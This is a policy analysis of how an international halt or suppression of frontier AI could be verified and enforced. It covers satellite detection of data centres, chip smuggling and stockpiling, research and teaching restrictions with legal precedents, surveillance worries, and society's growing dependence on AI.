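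A sales record may name a chip's owner without giving its location. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations make AI data centres recognisable in satellite images. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covered 99 sites that its researchers had located using public sources.

Small sites are much harder to recognise. One automated system for analysing satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as the approximate limit of reliable detection, although that figure comes from a single analysis and intelligence agencies may do better.

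| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | How easy it is to spot | Time to exceed the treaty's limit | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Very hard to hide | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers on a small building | 1 day | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days | 16 years |
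| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 160 years |

The times use the treaty's assumption about how efficiently chips are used. At the slower speed used earlier for Grok 4, they would be about two and a half times as long.

A site with 1,000 chips could break the treaty within two weeks, and satellites would probably miss it. The site would need years to match frontier models unless algorithms kept improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years it could train a model that matches Grok 4 in under a month.

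Electricity records are of limited help in finding AI computing sites. A utility would notice a customer drawing 10 megawatts day and night, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. A site with 100 chips uses no more electricity than a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those.

A government hiding its own data centre could also generate the electricity on site. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that 10,000 chips would need one tank truck of diesel a day. Including servers and cooling would probably raise that to nearly two. Either figure means hundreds of deliveries a year that foreign intelligence agencies could notice.

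A nuclear reactor wouldn't need those deliveries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. A project of that size also needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it.

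### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to distinguish training from inference (running finished models). They could require slow cables between the chips. *Article VII* from If Anyone Builds It explains that, with 2025 methods, training involves much more communication between chips than inference does, so slow cables would effectively limit the chips to inference. Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun a sample to check that the results match. Cameras and power meters would help them notice undeclared work.

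Eventually the chips themselves could report where they are and what they are doing. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to make such features secure against a government trying to defeat them. Plan A projects that monitoring equipment for data centres will be ready in one or two years. It puts the initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

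If none of this satisfied a rival government, the owner could disconnect the chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that they were off. This would be simple and reliable, but it would end the use of existing models, so a halt could turn into suppression if its members didn't trust the monitoring equipment.

### How governments could lose the option

In August 2026, Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, analysed fifteen developments that might prevent governments from restraining AI later. He sorted them into four groups and judged how easily people could reverse each development.

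| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of chip production | |
| Limits on training | | Developers learn to train on scattered chips; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach needs much less training compute |
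| Dangerous models | | | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; somebody releases a model that can spread by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; countries refuse inspections; threats against cheats aren't credible | Society depends on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | |

Barnett calls a model dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, greatly help somebody build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that automated AI research would count even if it seemed harmless in other ways.

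All five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software. Nobody can take back a published algorithm, for example. The four reversible ones depend mostly on trust and political will, so a country that refuses inspections this year could accept them next year. Barnett is less certain about hardware, and writes that its widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible".

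These developments would also make one another worse. Untracked chips would be more dangerous if people could train models on scattered hardware, and better algorithms would let people do more with each chip. Inspectors would then have to visit smaller sites, which more governments would find unacceptable.

Barnett sees no clear point of no return because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Before training a model, developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do, and they lack a good test for whether a model could start a rapid series of improvements on its own. He recommends acting early because governments might not realise until afterwards that they had waited too long. They could put location tracking in new chips, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and encourage small customers to rent chips from large data centres instead of buying them.

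These judgements come from one author, Barnett, who doesn't attach probabilities to them and works at MIRI, which favours a halt. Some trends could also make enforcement easier. The five largest American owners hold a rising share of AI compute, and the biggest data centres are getting easier to see. Barnett answers that the number of untracked chips matters more than the percentage. If 5% of 20 million chips are untracked, that is a million chips, and if the total reaches 50 million, governments will have to account for 98% to keep the untracked number at a million.

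His recommendations would also help a government that doesn't want a halt to enforce export controls or assess a rival. IFP, a think tank that wants the United States to extend its lead in AI, also recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing abroad. In the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), scientific advisers call computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do.

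### Smuggling and stockpiling

Smugglers have already evaded chip controls on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000, enough for a frontier training run if they had all been in one place. Smuggled chips are a particular problem for inspectors because official records may list the wrong owner or country.

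The draft treaty would make chip smuggling harder by requiring anyone with a large cluster, in any country, to register it. Today smugglers can get chips from countries where companies may legally own as many as they like. But the treaty would exempt small clusters, so a thousand buyers with 15 H100s each could secretly pool 15,000. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice such purchases.

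Stockpiling may be a bigger problem than smuggling, because governments could do it before the treaty took effect. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START nuclear treaty on and off for nine years. If the number of chips kept growing at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, 94% of the chips in existence after three years of AI negotiations would have been made since the talks began. Any government that expected an agreement could buy extra chips and put some in secret sites. Such stockpiles would be much easier to trace if governments started recording sales before negotiations began.

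### Military sites and countries that refuse

Governments may not want foreign inspectors near military computers. The draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Inspectors could also compare the number of chips factories delivered with the number a government declared. This would work well for future deliveries, but not for chips armed forces acquired before anyone kept proper records.

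Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to check compliance with many kinds of AI agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. These obstacles matter much more for suppression than for a halt. Inspectors enforcing a halt could focus on large data centres and ignore the computers inside drones, but governments that wanted to stop all advanced AI from running would have to check those too.

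A small country that refused to join would be manageable. Members could refuse to sell it chips and, if necessary, stop it from renting them. They could also make informal arrangements with places like Taiwan, which can't easily take part in a treaty alongside China. Taiwan isn't formally a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and allows international inspections of its nuclear facilities.

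All of the plans would fail if the United States or China refused to join. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, or 3.3 million H100-equivalents if the world total is 33 million. That is enough for 33 simultaneous training runs of 100,000 chips each, and China also has its own chip factories. If the United States stayed out, well over half of the world's AI chips would be outside the agreement.

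### The case against a deal

The most serious objection to these plans is that inspections can't settle the terms of an agreement between the United States and China. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two governments would still disagree about who keeps the lead. Plan A gives China access to American research methods and time to catch up, so China might accept it and the United States might refuse for the same reason. If an agreement instead preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back.

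Cheating might also be worthwhile. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret programme would win the race at less than 10% and concludes that trying wouldn't be worth it. A reader of its blog objected that China would gain even if its secret programme failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States in the meantime. Even a chance that low might tempt a government that valued victory highly, especially if the only penalty for getting caught was a return to the race. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project admits that it remains very uncertain about secret programmes.

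Their optimism makes more sense for Plan A than for a halt. If China hid 1.5% of its chips, it would have about 50,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train one model the size of Grok 4 each year. Under Plan A, legal developers would keep improving their models with millions of chips, so a secret programme would struggle to keep up. Under a halt, legal developers would stop improving their models, and the secret programme might eventually overtake them.

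Supporters of an agreement reply that the superpowers have accepted intrusive inspections before. START, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. The two sides shared data from missile tests and inspected each other's sites hundreds of times in the first few years. Under an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories around the clock and weigh large vehicles as they left. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras.

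These precedents are good evidence that hostile governments can accept inspectors, but weaker evidence that inspections could enforce a halt to AI. A few hidden missiles would have made little difference between countries with thousands of warheads each, so START's inspectors could tolerate small errors. A single secret AI project could matter far more if it produced a model that could speed up its own development. START also let both sides keep a powerful deterrent, whereas a halt would require rival governments to give up a technology that each hoped would put it ahead.

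Arms-control agreements don't last forever. START and its successor, New START, constrained the two largest nuclear arsenals for most of three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran broke down much sooner, when the United States withdrew in 2018. Plan A therefore aims to finish the most dangerous stage of AI development within a decade or two. The draft treaty has no fixed end date and might have to last for decades.

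None of the proposals has enough political support today. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this about their treaty, and Plan A gives something like its own plan a 5–20% chance of happening. The hope is that a crisis would change leaders' minds. Barnett adds that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be willing to punish cheats. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that both countries' leaders would become equally frightened at about the same time.

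### Why suppression would be much harder than a halt

Inspectors enforcing a halt would mainly have to find sites large enough to train a frontier model. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Many of those contain few AI chips. Checking them all would be a large job, but the work of nuclear inspectors shows that it is realistic.

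Once somebody had trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also have to find anyone who might be running it. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, and a copy of the model could run on a cluster much too small to count as a data centre. The draft treaty wouldn't require the cluster's owner to register it, because thirteen H100s can hold a one-terabyte model and the treaty's limit is sixteen.

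Governments could lower the limit, but Scher and colleagues already expect a 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce. At registered sites, inspectors would have to check which model was running or what people were using it for, not just whether anyone was training a new one. Barnett thinks containing a dangerous model in this way could be "prohibitively difficult". Inspectors would still need to make these checks even if the developer deleted its own copy, because nobody could prove that it was the only one.

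If governments accounted for 99.9% of the world's 33 million H100-equivalents, which would be an extremely good result, they would miss 33,000. That is only a third of what a 100,000-chip training run needs, and the missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, so a halt on training would hold at least until algorithms improved. But those chips could still run about 2,500 copies of a dangerous model, at 13 chips per copy.

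Krueger's plan would reduce that number over time, because nobody could replace the missing chips when they failed. Even if a fifth of the remaining chips failed every year, about 3,500 would still work after ten years, enough for roughly 270 copies.

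## What would curbing education and computing cost?

Even perfect control of AI chips would leave researchers free to improve algorithms, and each improvement reduces the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Governments could respond by restricting research, which would at first affect a few thousand specialists but could spread to universities and schools. They could also extend controls from the data centres of a few large companies to smaller and smaller computers, and these controls could eventually reach anyone with a gaming PC.

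### Restrictions on knowledge, from narrow to broad

| Restriction | What it would prevent | Who would bear the cost | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy for particular results | Other developers copying a cheaper way to train models | The discoverers, and anyone who would have built on their work | Scher and colleagues |
| Bans on certain research | The discovery of such methods | AI companies, chip designers and some academics | Scher and colleagues |
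| Monitoring leading researchers | Secret projects that need them | Several thousand people, and perhaps many more in related fields | Scher and colleagues |
| Limits on machine-learning courses | The training of new specialists | Millions of students and their future employers | None of the main plans, though the draft treaty bans teaching prohibited research |
| Limits on mathematics and computer science | Growth in the number of people who could learn AI | Almost everyone | None of the main plans |

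AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret from competitors, so mandatory secrecy would change the least. But secrecy would only stop a method from spreading, and the company that discovered the method could keep using it.

Plan A would instead require companies to publish the research behind their new models, though they could no longer publish the weights, according to Astral Codex Ten. The aim is to stop one company or country from dominating AI. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. But the published methods would also help anyone with hidden chips.

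### What the draft treaty says about research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their treaty would restrict research only if it brought the world materially closer to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, or made the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
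- ways to train models on scattered chips or get round the treaty's limits
- advances in manufacturing AI-related chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would classify each restricted activity as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled activities. Countries could not support prohibited research in any way, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

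The ban on teaching therefore covers prohibited research, not machine learning as a subject. A lecturer could presumably still explain how neural networks work, but couldn't help a doctoral student find a cheaper way to train a general-purpose model. Many cases would be less clear. If a hospital team found a way to train its scan-reading model on a tenth of the usual data, and the method also worked for language models, the team would have made a restricted discovery by accident. The treaty would require a secure system for reporting such discoveries and keeping them from spreading.

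American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures would apply to people who used to do restricted research and to people in "adjacent areas". The cost depends heavily on how broadly officials interpret that phrase. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and that about a million work for the main AI hardware companies.

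They expect intelligence agencies to notice any large secret project, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers could explore an entirely different approach to AI. The restrictions would probably work better against companies than against small groups.

The case for accepting these costs is that chip limits would otherwise stop working. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two and a half years one H100 could do the work of the 16 that the treaty lets people keep unregistered. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could make the limits obsolete before inspectors could react.

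### Why broad limits on education would be so costly

To train a model, a computer multiplies large tables of numbers, measures how wrong the result is, and uses calculus to work out how to adjust each weight. None of this mathematics is specific to AI. The calculus rule involved dates from the 17th century, and the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described the basic method of adjusting step by step in 1847.

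Engineers multiply the same kinds of tables to work out whether a bridge will stand. Hospital scanners use similar mathematics to turn X-ray measurements into an image. Medical statisticians estimate a patient's risk of disease with logistic regression, which is mathematically the same as a neural network with a single unit. A university couldn't remove the mathematics of AI from its courses and still train competent engineers or statisticians.

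Machine-learning courses would be easier to single out, but most of their students never work on frontier models. About 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's online course, according to Scher and colleagues. Even if all 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies had taken it, they would make up only about 0.1% of its students, so banning it would mostly have affected other people. Many of those people use machine learning to detect fraud, forecast electricity demand or read medical scans.

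Limits on education would also work slowly, because most of today's specialists would still be working ten years after the last course closed. They could teach others privately, and people could also learn from existing AI models.

The limits would also make a halt harder to end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their proposed halt once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Both alignment researchers and the inspectors who would check how data centres were being used need to understand machine learning. A government that stopped teaching the subject would eventually run short of both.

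### Bostrom's easily made nuclear weapons

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world in which such drastic measures might seem reasonable. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

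Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But few physicists would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he persuaded the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the government would have to close university physics departments and force out many staff and students. Those people would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Others would leak the secret, and foreign scientists would discover it for themselves.

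Governments could try to confiscate glass or batteries instead. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the public might support this after a few cities had been destroyed, but enforcing it would take informants, frequent police raids on homes and constant digital surveillance.

For the same reasoning to justify limits on AI education, several things would have to be true:

1. A small group could use AI to devastate civilisation. Bostrom sets a high bar for this, such as the death of 15% of the world's population.
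2. The group could do it with computers that ordinary people own. Otherwise governments could control the hardware instead, as they control uranium.
3. Lack of knowledge would be the main thing stopping the group.
4. Nobody could build an adequate defence in time.

The second condition doesn't hold today, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips. If better algorithms made it hold, the third would probably fail, because by then many people would know the methods, and somebody might have published a dangerous model that others could run without understanding it. Limits on education would help only if dangerous AI became cheap to build while very few people knew how. Somebody might discover such a method suddenly, but keeping that method secret would then make more sense than closing computer science departments.

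In Bostrom's story, closing the physics departments doesn't even work. His practical suggestions for biology are much narrower. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. The equivalent for AI would be to let people rent chips in monitored data centres.

### Nuclear secrets and encryption code

The United States has restricted nuclear information since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Information about making atomic weapons is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government, unless officials decide to release it.

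In March 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the information together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar material. Scher and colleagues note that dropping the case left unsettled whether the "born secret" rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

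Secrecy about nuclear weapons did little to delay a determined government. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb by 1949, but Bostrom writes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Few other countries have built one, though that is at least partly because plutonium and enriched uranium are so hard to produce. AI would be harder to keep secret because its researchers spent decades publishing their methods.

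American courts also considered whether the government could stop people from publishing encryption programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued in 1995 because he needed an export licence to publish one he had written. An appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999 and later agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued because he wanted to put encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In his case, another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the right to free speech covers a program's source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not decide whether national security could still justify restrictions.

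Under these rulings, an American ban on publishing or teaching AI methods would very likely face a serious legal challenge. A limit on large training runs would be much safer legally, because running 100,000 chips isn't a way of expressing an idea. If American courts struck down the research ban, it could cause trouble between the treaty's two leading members. Chinese courts would be unlikely to do the same, so China might conclude that only its own researchers had to obey the ban.

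### The Dutch ban on Iranian students

Governments have also tried to limit who can study a dangerous subject. In December 2006 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737 to restrain Iran's nuclear programme (full text in United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment*, 2006). The council "decided" that countries must block sales of nuclear equipment, but only "called upon" them to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals that would help the programme, which is usually a request rather than an obligation.

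The Netherlands responded by excluding Iranian nationals from five sites and several master's programmes unless they had an exemption. This affected people with no known link to Iran's weapons work. Nasser Kalantar, who has Dutch and Iranian passports, had been a nuclear physicist at the University of Groningen since 1993. He and some of his doctoral students could no longer attend meetings at nuclear facilities such as Petten, according to UKrant's *Kalantar is waiting for the apology*.

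A student, a doctoral candidate and a professor challenged the rule as discriminatory, unnecessary and ineffective. The district court agreed with them in 2010 and the appeal court upheld its decision in 2011, according to their press release, *Gerechtshof*. But ministers explained in a letter to parliament that the appeal ruling covered only the claimants and the rule stayed in force for everyone else (Tweede Kamer, 2011).

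In December 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against the government, saying that the Netherlands could comply with UN sanctions without treating Iranians differently, as other countries had done (DutchNews, *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court*, 2012). *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference* (Busstra, 2014) explains that the judges also had to consider how a country's UN obligations relate to its other international obligations. Two months after the ruling, Iranian students still needed permits for nine master's degrees (DutchNews, *The Netherlands continues to discriminate against Iranian students*, 2013).

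The government changed the rule in November 2013. The new version, published in Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2013), required students and researchers of every nationality to get an exemption to study the most sensitive subjects. It did not cover bachelor's courses. The six listed areas were all at Delft University of Technology and included reactor physics, hypersonic aerodynamics and a student rocket project. The education minister had to grant an exemption unless the risk was unacceptably high.

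It is hard to tell whether any of this slowed Iran down. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium when the council passed the resolution and about 19,000 by 2013, but it might have progressed faster with more foreign-trained specialists. Governments evidently still see some value in such limits. The Netherlands tightened its screening of students and researchers in missile-related fields in 2019 (Staatscourant, 2023). In September 2025 the UN brought back every provision of Resolution 1737, including the one on teaching, after a ten-year-old agreement with Iran broke down (AKP, *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*, 2025).

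The 2013 Dutch rule is probably the best model for limiting AI teaching, because it covers a few advanced subjects, treats all nationalities equally and doesn't restrict ordinary degrees. But it was practical partly because few places teach those subjects. Delft, for example, is the only Dutch university with its own nuclear reactor. AI teaching would probably be harder to limit, because a student can learn a great deal about AI with a laptop and a rented chip.

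### From AI chips to all advanced chips

Restrictions on computing can also start narrowly, with rules that apply only to AI chips and would barely affect most people. Scher and colleagues say inspectors can tell today's AI chips from phone processors because the AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits. One guess, published on Astral Codex Ten, is that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent.

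The next step would be to restrict gaming hardware. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 does about a fifth as much AI computation as an H100, so about 80 of them equal 16 H100s. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, one such card could do the work of those 80 after four years, provided the model fitted in its memory.

Plan A would leave consumer devices alone unless their production was on course to reach about twice today's level. Governments might then cap production and make manufacturers buy permits, require chips that can't train AI, or do both. The forecast that consumer computing power will not double until the mid-2030s assumes no AI-driven economic boom and counts only hardware. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the gain would equal a doubling of hardware in less than eight months. Limits based only on hardware production could therefore come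 far too late. This matters less if legal AI systems also improve and help defend against older ones, as Plan A intends.

Redesigning the chips may not work either. Several readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that graphics and AI use much of the same mathematics, so a chip that couldn't train AI might also run games poorly. They also expected manufacturers to design products just below any legal limit.

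Both worries have some basis. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that was designed to slow down when used to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia then accidentally released software that removed the restriction, and by 2022 miners had found ways round it on most such cards. In 2023 the US restricted exports of the faster RTX 4090 to China, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version that it could legally sell there. Governments can make gaming cards less useful for AI, but they would probably have to keep changing the rules.

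Restricting all advanced chips would be much more expensive. Krueger's plan to close the leading factories would make new phones, laptops and scientific computers scarcer or less capable. *Slowing Moore's Law* warns that restricting chipmaking would probably put a minimum price on computing power, which would particularly hurt poorer countries. It adds that slower economic growth leads to more deaths.

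Even the draft treaty would affect ordinary devices. Its ban on research into better ways of making AI-related chips could slow progress in phone processors, which use many of the same manufacturing methods. Members would also need authorisation to sell advanced non-AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which might make new computers harder to buy there.

### What the memory shortage shows about prices

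Stopping AI chip production could make phones cheaper at first, because AI chips and consumer devices are made with parts from the same factories. Memory makers can use the same production lines for the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and the ordinary memory in phones. In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce, which raised the prices of phones and computers. Such shortages probably hurt buyers of cheap phones most, because memory makes up a larger share of their phones' cost.

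High-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to the memory maker Micron. The memory in an AI chip with 288 gigabytes therefore uses as much silicon as the memory in more than 100 phones with 8 gigabytes each. If governments stopped AI chip production but left the factories open, memory makers could switch to ordinary products, probably over several months, and memory prices would fall.

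The savings might not last. Memory makers cut production when demand collapsed in 2023, and they would probably do so again. AI also pays for much of the progress in chipmaking. More than half of TSMC's revenue in 2025 came from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips. Without AI customers, TSMC would have less money for the new factories and methods that also improve phones. If governments closed every advanced chip factory, as Krueger proposes, phones would become scarcer immediately.

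### Would chip controls create a surveillance state?

Some critics worry more about the power that chip controls would give governments than about prices. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's computing power could use it to establish permanent authoritarian rule. The blogger considers this danger especially serious while democracy is weakening in many countries, and thinks drastic controls would probably create more risk than they removed.

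The essay argues that AI chips are harder to monitor than uranium, to which supporters of controls often compare them. Large amounts of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power station and ignore everyone who uses its electricity, whereas AI chips have countless legitimate uses. The author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The essay still accepts some export controls and checks on customers' identities.

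In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered a similar objection to Plan A by comparing its chip rules to American controls on medicines that people can abuse, such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can check. These rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but they haven't created a dictatorship, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them.

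Alexander also points out that people already accept a good deal of monitoring. Banks check their customers' identities, and OpenAI staff review some worrying conversations and debate whether to call the police. Plan A would improve privacy in one respect, by stopping companies from storing people's conversations with consumer AI systems.

The medicine comparison is convincing as long as only large data centres matter. But Alexander also mentions the ban on cocaine, which led to police raids and violent cartels. Governments can regulate Xanax by inspecting factories and pharmacies. Because they can't do that with cocaine, they search people and homes. Which comparison fits AI chips better depends on how much hardware someone needs to do something dangerous.

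The table assumes that training a dangerous model initially takes 100,000 H100s. It shows how long it would take for a smaller amount of hardware to be enough, using the slowest and fastest estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites.

| Hardware needed | At 3-fold yearly progress | At 60-fold yearly progress | Whom governments would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Now | Now | A small number of companies and governments |
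| 1,000 H100s | 4 years | 1 year | Many companies and research centres |
| 16 H100s | 8 years | 2 years | Small firms, university departments and a few individuals |
| One top gaming card | 12 years | 3 years | Anyone with a powerful home computer |

Alexander is right about the top row, but if these trends hold, the essay's objection becomes much stronger towards the bottom rows. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and say trying would be morally undesirable.

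The objection is also stronger for suppression than for a halt, because inspectors would have to check what much smaller computers were running, and perhaps what users were asking. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more invasive, which is one reason they want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model.

They also accept that officials could abuse their treaty, but argue that an uncontrolled race is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That is a good reply if somebody is about to build a superintelligence. If superintelligence is far away or impossible, people would get the surveillance without the benefit. The treaty would also give a leading role to China, which already has an authoritarian government.

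Research restrictions could reduce the need for surveillance of ordinary computers. If they slowed algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 20% a year, the hardware needed for a dangerous model would take about 72 years, instead of 12, to shrink from 100,000 H100s to one gaming card. The restrictions would take some freedom from a few thousand researchers, but could spare hundreds of millions of people from having their computers inspected. They would have to work in every country with capable researchers, though, because one leaked method could undo decades of delay.

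## Would a society that depends on AI choose to switch it off?

Governments will use inspections and research bans only if they want to restrain AI, and they may become less willing to do so as people come to rely on it. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, changing the technology is slow and expensive.

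This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution they would cause. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

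The dilemma doesn't always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial democracies have cleaned up many technologies after they spread. Estimated annual deaths from coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. But people kept their electricity throughout, so the example is better evidence that governments could make AI safer than that they could suppress it. The article also finds that risks are harder to manage when they come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which fits general-purpose AI.

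According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge saw long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be especially hard to correct. Nuclear power had all of these, and so do the data centres behind frontier AI. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Suppliers built extra power stations in case demand grew, and consumers then used more electricity because it was available. AI companies that build data centres ahead of demand have a similar reason to find uses for them.

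### How dependence forms

A society can come to depend on AI in several overlapping steps:

1. People get used to AI and plan their work around the time it saves.
2. They practise the older methods less, and new staff may never learn them.
3. Employers get rid of the fallback, for example by cancelling the old software or cutting the staff who used to do the work.
4. Companies borrow and build on the assumption that AI use will keep growing.
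5. Investors, employees and customers press politicians to protect it.

Someone who uses AI only out of habit can go back to the old way within days, but an employer that has cut its staff may need months or years to hire and train replacements. Even people who never use AI could lose money if it is switched off, because their pension funds may own shares in the companies that build it.

### How widely people use AI

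ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

These people vary greatly in how much they would lose without AI. In a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 American and British scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a survey of 5,000 office workers by the consulting firm Section, reported by Platformer, two-thirds of ordinary employees said AI saved them two hours a week or less, while more than 40% of executives said it saved them over eight. Forty per cent said they would be fine never using AI again. All these figures are people's own estimates, and Google, which helped produce the first study, sells AI.

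Banks use AI widely but have mostly kept people in charge of decisions. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator, 75% of financial firms used some form of AI, but 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. JPMorgan Chase said in 2025 that about 250,000 employees had access to its AI system and half of them used it roughly every day.

In February 2026, after a dispute about military uses, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the order in March. The six-month allowance suggests that the armed forces couldn't easily remove the models immediately, even though another company's models could replace them.

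Financial commitments may be harder to undo than habits. Fortune reported that Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Anthropic therefore needs AI use to keep growing quickly, and so do the companies it has committed to pay.

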